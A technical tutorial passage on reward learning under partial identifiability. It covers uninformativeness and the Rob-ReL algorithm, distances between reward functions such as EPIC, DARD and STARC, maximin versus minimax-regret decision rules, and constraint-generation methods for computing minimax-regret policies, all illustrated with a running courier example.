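The ranges for the Colombian subsidies show how wrong a prediction could be across all the payoffs that fit the data. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli apply a similar idea to any use of a learned reward. They calculate how much the user could still lose after making the best available choice, rather than checking only whether the candidate rewards lead to different results.

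### Feedback, uses and uninformativeness

In this framework, each piece of feedback is a constraint on the true reward. If a person says that one trajectory is at least as good as another, the first trajectory's return must be at least as high as the second's. New feedback can therefore shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it.

Each use of the reward has a set of possible choices and a loss function L(r, z), which gives the loss from choice z if r is the true reward. In planning, z is a policy and the loss is its regret in the target environment. If the user wants to know how much better one policy is than another, z is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference in return. The uninformativeness of the feedback for a use is

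the minimum over choices z of (the maximum over feasible r of L(r, z)).

An observation can be very informative for one use and much less so for another. Seeing the courier take the road has an uninformativeness of 0 for choosing between the two routes, because taking the road loses nothing under any candidate. The same observation has an uninformativeness of 0.5 for estimating how much better the road is, because the difference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best guess, 0.5, could be off by as much as 0.5.

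Once the road closes, the user must choose between the river and waiting, which is worth 0.4. The uninformativeness is then 0.24. Taking the river 60% of the time loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the river is worth nothing and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if it is worth 1, and no other policy has a smaller worst loss. The uninformativeness would also be 0.24 if nobody had watched the courier, so the observation does not help with this decision.

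A user can set a tolerable loss and accept the feedback if its uninformativeness does not exceed that loss. Even with a tolerance of zero, this test is slightly more lenient than the earlier one, because it requires only that some policy be optimal under every candidate reward, not that all candidates have the same set of optimal policies. The all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, can therefore stay in the feasible set without making the test fail.

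This guarantee covers only the choice that achieves the minimum, but most reward-learning methods plan with an arbitrary feasible reward. If that reward is zero everywhere, the planner could choose the river while the road is open and lose as much as 1, even though the uninformativeness is 0.

The reward that minimizes the worst loss when used for planning may not be feasible. Suppose only two rewards are feasible, and they give three actions the values (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Planning with either one loses 1 if the other is true. A reward that ranks the third action highest is not feasible, but planning with it loses only 0.5 whichever of the two is true.

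### Estimating how much better one policy is

The simplest case to solve is estimating the difference in return between two policies. Let m and M be the lowest and highest differences over the feasible set. For a guess k, the largest error occurs at one end of this range, so it is the larger of k − m and M − k. Raising k increases the first and reduces the second, so the worst error is smallest when they are equal:

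best estimate = (M + m)/2, worst error = (M − m)/2.

For the courier with the road closed, the river's value minus the value of waiting is between −0.4 and 0.6. The estimate with the smallest worst error is therefore the midpoint, 0.1, which could be off by as much as 0.5. The calculation involves no probabilities, so a positive estimate doesn't mean that the river is probably better.

The same two numbers also give the worst error of any other method's estimate. For example, a learner that returned the feasible reward (0.9, 0.8) would put the river 0.4 above waiting, which could be wrong by as much as 0.8. Using the midpoint instead of an arbitrary feasible reward can at best halve the worst error. There is no such limit in planning, as the all-zero reward showed.

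The result also depends on the assumed limits on rewards. If the river could be worth up to 10, the worst error would rise from 0.5 to 5. Lazzati and Metelli show in their paper on reward centroids that without limits, in some problems every policy has an infinite worst-case loss.

The worst error also depends on the model of behaviour. If the courier might accept a route up to 0.1 worse than the best one, the road's advantage over the river could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1, and the worst error in estimating it would rise from 0.5 to 0.55. A stricter model gives a smaller worst error, but if the model is wrong, the true reward may lie outside the feasible set, and the actual error could then be larger than the calculated worst case.

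### The Rob-ReL algorithm

In larger problems, finding m and M requires a search over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for three kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations from an agent whose regret is at most a known amount t
- comparisons of two trajectories
- comparisons of two policies, for example when a person watches two drivers and says who drives better

The feedback may come from different environments, as long as they share the same states, actions and number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

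Rob-ReL first estimates each policy's occupancy measure from recorded trajectories by counting how often the policy takes each action in each state. Demonstrations, unlike comparisons, also require it to explore the environment to estimate the transition probabilities, because it must compare the demonstrator with the best possible policy.

It then solves two problems, one for the lowest difference and one for the highest. The difference in return is linear in the reward, and so are the constraints from comparisons. A demonstration gives the constraint

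(best return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r) ≤ t.

The best return is a maximum of linear functions, so this constraint is convex. This makes both problems convex, so any locally best solution is also globally best.

To find the minimum, Rob-ReL assigns a penalty weight to each constraint and alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the reward to lower the difference in return plus the total penalty for violations, keeping every entry between 0 and 1. It then raises the weight of each violated constraint and lowers the weight of each constraint satisfied with slack, but never below zero. After many rounds, it averages the rewards from those rounds and computes the difference in return under that average. The search for the maximum works the same way in the other direction. This is a primal-dual subgradient method, with the rewards as primal variables and the penalty weights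 as dual variables.

The proof that this works assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some reward satisfies every constraint by a margin ξ. This keeps the Lagrange multipliers bounded. It also rules out demonstrations from an exactly optimal agent, because they set t = 0 and the left side of the constraint above is never negative. The user must either allow the demonstrator some regret or express the information differently. For example, the courier's choice violates strict feasibility when written as an exactly optimal demonstration, but not when written as the equivalent comparison "the road is at least as good as the river", which holds with a margin if the road is worth 1 and the river 0.

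If strict feasibility holds, then with a probability as high as the user chooses, the estimate's error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and the algorithm's estimate of the uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The number of trajectories the proof requires is proportional to 1/(ε²ξ²), so halving either ε or the margin ξ quadruples it. More trajectories reduce ε but not the uninformativeness.

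Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the algorithm with a simulated three-lane road. A person called Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left over five steps. The true difference is 0.39. The algorithm receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, all consistent with her values.

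Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It estimated the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that used an arbitrary consistent reward could be wrong by up to 1.64, if it picked a reward at one end of the range and the truth lay at the other. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the six pieces of feedback did not even show which policy Alice preferred. This small example had three unknown values and used exact occupancy measures and transition probabilities, so it does not test how well the algorithm works with limited data.

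### Distances between rewards that bound regret

Uninformativeness has to be recalculated for each use, but a suitable distance between two rewards can put an upper limit on the loss from every choice between policies in an environment. The ordinary distance between lists of numbers does not work. If the road and the river are worth (0.01, 0) under one reward and (0, 0.01) under another, the two rewards are very close, but the road is better under the first and the river is better under the second. The rewards (1, 0) and (0.01, 0) are much further apart, even though the road is better under both.

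Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance between rewards called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC subtracts averages from each reward so that potential shaping cancels, then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

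They prove that planning with one reward when another is true has a regret of at most

16K/(1 − γ) × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance),

where K is smaller the better the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. If the chosen distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the first factor could then reach 64,000, so the bound is informative only for tiny distances.

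EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so it is useful when the target environment is unknown. But a small EPIC distance can be misleading about any particular target. Suppose the road, waiting and the river are truly worth 1, 0.1 and 0, and the learned values are 1, 0 and 0.1. The correlation over the three options is about 0.98, so the EPIC distance is only 0.09. If the road closes, an agent following the learned reward chooses the river, the worse of the two remaining options. The loss of 0.1 is small compared with the size of the reward function, as EPIC's bound allows, but it is the largest loss possible once the road is closed.

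EPIC can also exaggerate differences. The taxi traveller with rewards of 10 and 0 makes the same choices at the current odds as the one with rewards of 5 and 20, but EPIC treats their rewards as different. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, since in some environments the agent's choices make no difference.

EPIC also has a problem with rewards learned from data. Its adjustment evaluates transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward can take almost any value on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that uses a model of the environment to stay close to realistic transitions. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained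 policies better than EPIC did, but it offers less protection if the transition probabilities change.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a given environment. One version first replaces the reward for each state and action with the average over next states of

R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s),

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy. The averaging removes redistribution among next states, and the V terms remove potential shaping. The next step divides the result by its size to remove the scale, and the last step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind to measure errors in inferred rewards. In the example with the closed road, it takes its maximum value of 1.

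Suppose a user switches from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under the true reward is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × (STARC distance),

where U is a constant for the environment. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Unlike EPIC's original bound, this one also covers policies that are not optimal.

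This is because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. The worst loss grows with the angle between the two rewards' directions. When the distance is scaled from 0 to 1, an angle of θ gives sin(θ/2). A slightly wrong discount factor can cause a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60°. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at right angles as having a distance near 0.5, but their formula gives about 0.71.

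These distances measure loss relative to the range of possible returns. Suppose the choice is between the river and waiting, where waiting is worth 0.40 and the river is worth 0.39 under one reward and 0.41 under another. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, because a wrong choice loses the whole range. That range is only 0.01, so a user who cares about absolute loss still needs the uninformativeness.

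Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a STARC distance that used the same scaling and measurement method. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the STARC estimates ranked four altered rewards correctly by their distance from the original. However, the estimate for a reward that differed only by shaping was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct value was 0. In large environments, such estimates may be good enough to rank rewards but not to calculate a bound on regret.

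Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unknown, so a user can only compare the candidates with one another. If the feasible set contains the true reward and all its members are close in the target environment, optimizing any of them loses little return relative to the range of possible returns. Agreement among a handful of learned rewards is weaker evidence. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, but rewards learned from the same data can share errors, as the reward-model ensembles did.

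## Choosing a rule for acting on all the candidate rewards

The user needs a rule for weighing the candidate rewards against one another, because knowing how much a wrong choice could lose is not enough to choose a policy. With the courier's road closed, taking the river instead of waiting loses 0.4 if the river is worth nothing and gains 0.6 if it is worth 1, and the courier's past choices fit both values. Every such rule has drawbacks, but the user can rule out some policies without one.

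### What all the candidates agree on

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every candidate reward and better under at least one. A user can discard dominated policies without deciding which candidates are likely. If one policy is optimal under every candidate, the user can adopt it. In the courier example, taking the road is such a policy while both routes are open.

Sometimes a policy is dominated only by a mixture of other policies. Suppose the road is closed and a broker charges 0.05 to toss a coin that decides between taking the river and waiting. The offer is worth 0.15 if the river is worth nothing and 0.65 if the river is worth 1, so neither the river nor waiting dominates it. But tossing your own coin does, because it is worth 0.05 more in either case.

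Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that when nothing is known about probabilities, avoiding dominated actions is the only advice that everyone should accept. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish between choices that a person can convince others are right and choices that others cannot convince the person are wrong. Dominance can justify a choice to everyone, but a user who prefers the river to waiting can at best make a choice that nobody can show is a mistake.

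Dominance may rule out very little. Taking the river with probability 0.7 is better than taking it with probability 0.2 if the river is worth more than 0.4, and worse if it is worth less. The same is true of any two probabilities, so none dominates another.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove a much more general result. They consider a planner who uses estimates with normally distributed errors to decide whether to replace the status quo with a new policy. If even perfect estimates might not show which policy is better, no decision rule is dominated, including one that ignores the estimates. One rule can dominate another only if it adopts the new policy at least as often when that policy is better and at most as often when it is worse. But the estimates can have the same distribution in both cases, so the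 two rules would have to adopt the new policy equally often. With normal errors, this is possible only if they are the same rule.

### Four rules for the rest

The user can plan with **one feasible reward**, whichever one the learning method returns. Lazzati and Metelli call this a best-case approach, because it works if that reward is the true one. They cite experiments in which it often generalised poorly.

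**Maximin.** Wald proposed this rule in 1950. For each policy, find the lowest return over the feasible set, then choose the policy for which this is highest. If d is a policy's occupancy measure and r a candidate reward, the user chooses d to maximise

the minimum over r of r·d.

**Minimax regret.** Savage suggested this rule in 1951. The user chooses d to minimise

the maximum over r of (the best possible value of r·g − r·d),

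where g ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to sequential problems with uncertain rewards. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever candidate is true.

Under the **weighted average** rule, the user gives each candidate reward a weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average return. Minimising average regret selects the same policy, because the average of the best possible returns does not depend on the policy chosen. Savage defended this rule in 1954 by proving that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising such an average.

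Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) combined averaging with maximin. Their rule averages each option's value under every weighting in a set, then picks the option whose lowest average is highest. Suppose waiting is worth 0.4, the river is worth either 0 or 1, and the user will say only that the probability of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6. The river's lowest average is 0.3, so the rule picks waiting. The corresponding regret rule picks the river, because its average regret is at most 0.28, compared with at most 0.36 for waiting.

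Manski applied these ideas to partial identification in 2000. Manski (2023) explains in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* that an identification problem leaves the decision-maker with a set of possibilities and no probabilities over them, the situation that maximin and minimax regret address.

### The courier solved

The table shows three policies for the closed road, with the river worth anything from 0 to 1.

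| Policy | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Take the river | 0 | 0.4 |
| Take the river with probability 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Maximin therefore favours waiting. Minimax regret favours the river if the user must pick one option, and the 60% mixture if the user can randomise. Planning with one consistent reward could give either answer.

The river's average value depends on how we weight the candidate rewards. If we weight every point in the triangle of feasible rewards equally, the average is 1/3 and waiting is better, but if we weight every possible value of the river equally, the average is 1/2 and the river is better.

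### Why randomising helps, and when it is unacceptable

The river and waiting do badly under different candidates, so randomising between them limits the regret under each. The worst regret is smallest when the two regrets are equal, which happens when the user takes the river 60% of the time. In general, if the advantage of one option over another could be anything from a negative number L to a positive number U, the worst regret is minimised by taking that option with probability U/(U − L), a formula that Montiel Olea and colleagues credit to Manski. Randomising does not help under maximin here, because taking the river with probability q has a lowest return of 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when the user always waits.

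The 0.24 is an average over the random draw, so the loss on a single parcel could still be 0.6. But with 1,000 parcels of the same kind, the user can send 600 by river and hold back 400. This guarantees a total loss of at most 240, while sending them all by river could lose 400.

Randomising is not always possible or acceptable. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) point out that an agent may be unable to randomise, and Montiel Olea and colleagues expect some policymakers to be reluctant to give a new policy to only part of a population. Two patients with the same illness might reasonably object if a random draw decided their treatment. In a single irreversible decision, the user may care more about the possible loss of 0.6 than about the average. Such a user can apply minimax regret to the unmixed options and take the river.

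*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows when the minimax regret rule randomises, for a broad class of problems with noisy data. The rule randomises if and only if even unlimited data would not reveal the better option and the remaining ambiguity is large relative to the sampling error.

In one of Montiel Olea and colleagues' examples, a planner has an estimate of a policy's effect in the most similar other country, with a standard error of 1, and believes that the effect at home differs from the effect there by at most k. If k is below about 1.25, the planner should adopt the policy whenever a weighted sum of the available estimates is positive. If k is larger, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret, and they can disagree. With k = 2 and an estimate of 1, one such rule gives the policy to about 77% of the population and another to about 79%. With an estimate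 of 2, the first gives it to everyone and the second to about 95%. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the rule that randomises least often.

These results depend on how the user measures regret and when the user decides. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that penalising the square of regret always leads to dividing the population, even without ambiguity. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) shows that a user with a set of prior distributions may choose one plan before seeing the data and prefer another afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a version of minimax regret that avoids these reversals.

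### Constants and units

Maximin can depend on a constant that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B. Waiting is worth 0.4 under both, and the river is worth 0 under A and 1 under B, so maximin favours waiting. Subtracting 1 from both values under B changes neither the regrets nor the choices of an agent with that reward. But the lowest value of waiting is now −0.6 and that of the river is still 0, so maximin favours the river.

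Fixing the value of waiting at 0.4 prevents this in the courier example, but behaviour alone rarely provides such a reference point. In a sequential problem, potential shaping can add the constant, so the maximin policy can depend on a potential that cannot be inferred from any choice.

The problem also arises in planning. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider how much electricity generation to build when many homes might switch to hydrogen heating. Hydrogen infrastructure would be expensive whatever the planner built, so the hydrogen scenario could determine the decision under a rule that minimises the highest cost. Using regret instead removes the infrastructure cost from the comparison.

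They also simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, drawing all the costs at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the highest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. The difference is small and might be larger or smaller in problems with more structure.

Maximin can also make evidence useless. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under a fairly weak condition, keeping the status quo is a maximin choice whatever the data show. The courier's user would likewise keep waiting until the evidence ruled out every river value below 0.4. Maximin is reasonable if falling below some absolute level would be a disaster. For example, a charity that must pay its staff next month may rightly care more about its lowest possible bank balance than about missed opportunities. But an inferred reward usually lacks the meaningful zero that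 a bank balance has.

Regret avoids the problem with constants but still requires a common unit. If we halve both values under the original candidate B, the largest regret from waiting falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the river's stays at 0.4, so minimax regret now favours waiting if the user cannot randomise. Maximin also requires a common unit. Suppose one option is worth 0.4 under A and 1 under B, and another is worth 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B. Maximin favours the second option, but halving the values under B makes it favour the first.

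Behaviour often doesn't determine this unit. One response is to divide each candidate's regrets by the difference between its best and worst returns. The user would then take the river with probability 0.5, whatever the original units. But this gives a weak preference for the river the same weight as a strong one.

### The bounds shape the answer

Worst-case regret can be infinite if the rewards are unbounded, so the user must bound them. Lazzati and Metelli note that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces.

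In the courier example, changing the range of possible rewards changes the decision, even though the courier's behaviour is the same. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest regret is 0.4 for the river and 0.6 for waiting. If they lie between −1 and 1, another common convention, the river could be worth −1 and its largest regret rises to 1.4. A user who cannot randomise should then wait rather than take the river, and one who can should take the river with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6.

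A bound is easier to defend if it comes from evidence. Regan and Boutilier use bounds from experts, users' answers to questions and observed behaviour. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, face a similar problem when deciding whom to offer job training, because people who chose training in the past may have differed from others in ways the data do not record. They bound the influence of these hidden differences by checking how much each recorded characteristic matters when they leave it out. A method that assumes no hidden differences offers training to nearly everyone. As they allow for larger hidden differences, their method offers it to fewer people and favours those with more education but lower past earnings.

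Even with good bounds, a few extreme candidates may determine the answer. Anderson and Zachary prove that if the decision consists of n continuous quantities, then under standard conditions at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. The courier's user chooses one quantity, the probability of taking the river, and only the river values 0 and 1 matter. It is therefore worth checking, before acting on a minimax result, whether anyone could plausibly have the preferences that produce the worst case.

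### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Suppose a footpath opens, and its value is 0.65 × (1 − y), where y is the value of the river. The regrets at the two extremes are now:

| Option | If the river is worth 0 | If the river is worth 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Wait | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Footpath | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the footpath changes the minimax regret choice from the river to waiting, even though nobody takes the footpath. Randomising does not remove the effect, since the best probability of taking the river falls from 0.6 to 0.35 and the footpath still goes unused. Maximin favours waiting with or without the footpath, because an option's lowest return does not depend on what else is available.

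People can exploit this sensitivity. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is uniquely best in some scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable option that the planner will not choose. A company bidding for a contract could therefore submit a second proposal just to help its first. They also prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that avoids such reversals must amount to a weighted average.

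Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski replies that a decision-maker only needs to choose well from the options actually available, and that Chernoff did not show that letting an undesirable option affect the choice leads to worse outcomes. This is a good reply when the options are fixed, but it is less convincing when an interested party can add options or when it is unclear which policies count as available.

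Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones only if the new option is strictly better than all of them under at least one candidate reward. The footpath mattered because it would be the best option if the river were worth little.

Maximin and minimax regret thus have complementary weaknesses. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) began the study of such rules through the conditions they satisfy. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) extends this work to cases where the possible payoffs differ between states of the world. It assumes that the ranges of payoffs overlap and considers rules that meet a shared set of conditions, such as treating all states alike. Among these rules, only maximin is unaffected both by adding options and by mixing every option with the same fixed payoff. Only minimax regret is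 unaffected both by adding options that are never uniquely best and by mixing every option with the same risk, even if that risk's payoff differs between states. None of these rules has all of these properties.

### The trouble with weights

How a weighted average of the candidate rewards ranks two options doesn't depend on which other options are available or on constants added to a candidate. But someone has to choose the weights, and small changes in them can change the decision. In an example from Halpern and Leung, a delivery robot has fallen and broken either 1 or 10 cupcakes. Continuing yields 10,000 if 1 is broken and −10,000 if 10 are, while going back yields 0. Checking the box first subtracts 4,999 but tells the robot which choice is right. If the two cases are equally likely, checking is best on average. If the probability of 1 broken cupcake is 51%, continuing is best, and if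 it is 49%, going back is best.

A small error in the probabilities does little harm here. At 51%, checking averages 101 and continuing averages 200, so a user who wrongly assumed equal probabilities would check and lose only 99 on average, with 10,000 at stake. Large errors in the probabilities are a more serious danger.

Observing more behaviour cannot correct such an error when the candidate rewards predict the same choices. They assign the same probability to any record of those choices, so Bayesian updating leaves their relative weights unchanged.

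Halpern and Leung propose a compromise that multiplies each probability distribution's expected regret by a weight and then minimises the largest result. As evidence arrives, distributions that explain it poorly get less weight. But this method also leaves unchanged the relative weights of rewards that the evidence can't distinguish.

### Matching the rule to the problem

Planning with a single consistent reward is safe if the user has checked that the ambiguity does not affect the intended use, or that every candidate leads to nearly the same result. Otherwise its only clear advantage is that it is easy to compute.

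Maximin suits problems where a result below some level would be unacceptable, provided that returns under the different candidate rewards share a zero point and a unit. It is a poor choice when the reward is inferred only from observed behaviour, because behaviour usually doesn't determine the zero point or the unit.

Minimax regret is better suited to inferred rewards, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the result and because it counts missed opportunities. It requires credible bounds, comparable units and a list of options that nobody can manipulate. Mixing is most attractive when the user can divide many similar cases between the options. It is less attractive when people are entitled to equal treatment or when a single bad outcome would be hard to bear.

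A weighted average is better when there is independent evidence for the weights, such as a survey of similar people, and when losses in some decisions can offset gains in others. If the weights are largely guesswork, the user can at least calculate how much they would have to change to alter the decision. For the courier, the river is the better choice on average if its average value exceeds 0.4.

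## Computing a policy with the smallest worst-case regret

With the courier's road closed, only the river's value was unknown, so we could find the minimax-regret policy by comparing two regrets. A larger problem may have hundreds of unknown rewards, and the calculation then becomes a game against an adversary. The user picks a policy with occupancy measure d. The adversary sees it, then picks a feasible reward r and a rival policy with occupancy measure g to maximize the user's loss, r·g − r·d.

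### Why the worst case is hard to find

Finding the best rival for a fixed reward is ordinary planning. When the rival is fixed instead, finding the worst reward is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

The difficulty comes from choosing the reward and the comparison policy together. The best return is a convex function of the reward, so regret can have separate peaks at different corners of the feasible set. Suppose the user takes the river half the time. The regret is 0.3 if the river is worth 1, falls to zero if it is worth 0.4, and rises to 0.2 if it is worth nothing. A search that starts with the river worth 0.3 and moves toward higher regret ends with the river worth nothing, so it misses the larger regret at the other end. Rob-ReL avoids this problem because it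 compares two fixed policies.

With one unknown reward, we can check both ends of its interval. But if each of 50 rewards can lie anywhere in its own interval, the feasible set has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion.

*Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009), a doctoral thesis that includes joint work with Shie Mannor, proves that the problem is hard in general. Even deciding whether a given policy's largest regret is at least 1 is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every instance would therefore also quickly solve many famous problems that have no known fast method.

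The proof encodes a yes-or-no problem in the rewards. The user's policy earns exactly −1. The alternative leads to forks, each with two branches whose unknown rewards lie between −1 and 0 and add up to −1. Further linear constraints link the rewards at different forks. A rival policy can earn 0, giving the user a regret of 1, only if one branch at every fork is worth exactly 0. Which branch is worth 0 then represents a yes or a no at each fork, so computing the largest regret shows whether any combination of answers satisfies the constraints.

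The problem may be hard even with independent intervals. *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* (2005) proves that minimax regret is NP-hard for linear programmes in which each coefficient of the objective has its own interval. But planning problems are a special kind of linear programme, so the result does not rule out a faster method for them.

Working backwards from state to state, as ordinary planning does, doesn't seem possible either. Regan and Boutilier point out that this would let the adversary choose rewards separately at each stage. For example, the river could be worth 1 today and 0 tomorrow, although no candidate reward gives it both values.

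Choosing the policy is the easier half of the problem, because it means minimising the largest regret, which is a convex function of d. If the feasible set has only a few corners, the whole problem is easy. The user plans once for each corner, then solves a single linear programme to find the policy whose largest regret at those corners is smallest. Someone with ten candidate rewards could do this, and Xu's proof shows that the policy's regret would be no larger for any weighted average of the ten than its largest regret among them.

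### Maximin and fixed rivals

Maximin is easier to compute than minimax regret because it doesn't compare the policy with a rival policy. If linear inequalities define the set of feasible rewards, finding the reward that gives a particular policy its lowest return is a linear programme. This minimisation has an equivalent maximisation, called its dual. Replacing the minimisation with its dual turns the whole problem into one linear programme that finds the policy.

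The problem is also manageable when the rival policy is fixed. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat learning from an expert as a game in which the learner's score is its return minus the expert's. The reward is a weighted average of k known features, and an adversary chooses the weights. In each round, their algorithm computes a policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. At the end, the learner follows one of these policies, chosen at random. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of k.

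Apart from estimation and approximation errors, the learner does at least as well as the expert on average, for any weights. It can do better if the expert performs poorly on every feature. Without an expert, Syed and Schapire set the expert's return to zero, which gives the maximin policy.

This guarantee is weaker than a bound on regret, because a policy that matches a mediocre expert may still be much worse than the best one. If the environment has changed, there may also be no expert to compare with. For example, nobody has watched the courier choose between the river and waiting.

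### Adding one worst case at a time

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 constraint generation method avoids listing every corner of the feasible set. It starts with a short list of rewards, finds the best policy against that list, then looks for a reward that makes this policy do worse. The method requires a bounded feasible set defined by linear inequalities. Limits on individual rewards, comparisons between trajectories and a fully recorded optimal policy all provide such inequalities.

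The first step in each round is the **master problem**. Its variables are the entries of d and a number δ, the largest regret on the current list. It minimises δ subject to

rᵢ·gᵢ − rᵢ·d ≤ δ

for every listed reward rᵢ and its best policy gᵢ. Further linear constraints ensure that some policy can actually produce d. For each state, the total occupancy must equal γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs, plus 1 − γ if it is the starting state. The master problem is therefore a linear programme. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability of taking action a there.

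The **subproblem** then searches the whole feasible set for the reward and rival that give this policy its largest regret. It maximises (1 − γ)V(s₀) − r·d, where V(s₀) is the rival's value at the starting state and the factor 1 − γ puts both terms on the same scale. The constraints are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over next states)

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M × (1 − I(s, a)).

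I(s, a) is a switch that equals 1 for the rival's action in each state and 0 for the others, and M is a constant large enough that the last constraint has no effect when the switch is 0. Together, the constraints force V(s) to equal the value of the best action. Without the switches, V could be arbitrarily large. Because some variables must be whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer programme, and solving it takes nearly all the computing time.

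The master problem includes only some of the possible rewards, so δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret. The subproblem gives the current policy's true largest regret, which is an upper bound. If the bounds are equal, the policy is optimal and the method stops. Otherwise, it adds the new reward and rival to the list and solves the master problem again. A user can also stop early, since the current policy's largest regret exceeds the minimax regret by at most the gap between the bounds.

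### Two rounds for the courier

Let q be the probability of taking the river. The list initially contains only a river value of 1. Under that reward the best rival takes the river, so the regret is 1 − (q + 0.4(1 − q)) = 0.6(1 − q). Solving the master problem gives q = 1 and δ = 0. Solving the subproblem shows that this policy has a regret of 0.4 if the river is worth nothing and the rival waits. The bounds, now 0 and 0.4, still differ, so the method adds this case to the list.

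In the second round, the master problem minimizes δ subject to 0.6(1 − q) and 0.4q both being at most δ. The solution is q = 0.6, with δ = 0.24. The subproblem has two possible settings of the switches. If the rival takes the river, which is worth y, the regret is y − (0.6y + 0.16), which is largest at y = 1. If the rival waits, the regret is 0.4 − (0.6y + 0.16), which is largest at y = 0. Both maxima are 0.24, so the bounds are equal and the method stops with the 60% mixture found earlier.

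### Relaxing the switches

To save time, Regan and Boutilier also tried letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the subproblem into a linear programme. The computed V can then be too high, so they keep only the reward from its solution and calculate the best policy for that reward by ordinary planning.

In the courier example, the relaxed subproblem picks the wrong reward when q = 0.5. It chooses a river value of 0 and sets V to 0.625, although neither option is worth more than 0.4 there, so the regret appears to be 0.425. Planning with that reward corrects the regret to 0.2, but the maximum regret is 0.3, at a river value of 1.

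The corrected figure is therefore only a lower bound on the policy's largest regret. The method may stop because it finds no worse reward, even though one exists. Its final δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret, so it cannot provide a guarantee against large losses.

In random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, the exact method took seconds, and the gap between its bounds shrank fastest at the start. Its running time rose steeply with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier considered exact computation feasible only for small problems. With the relaxation, the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10% and did not increase with the number of states. They could measure this error only where they could compute the exact answer, so the result is weak evidence about large problems. In a model of two computer servers sharing resources, with 90 states and 10 actions,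 each relaxed calculation took less than 3 seconds.

### Listing the possible rivals

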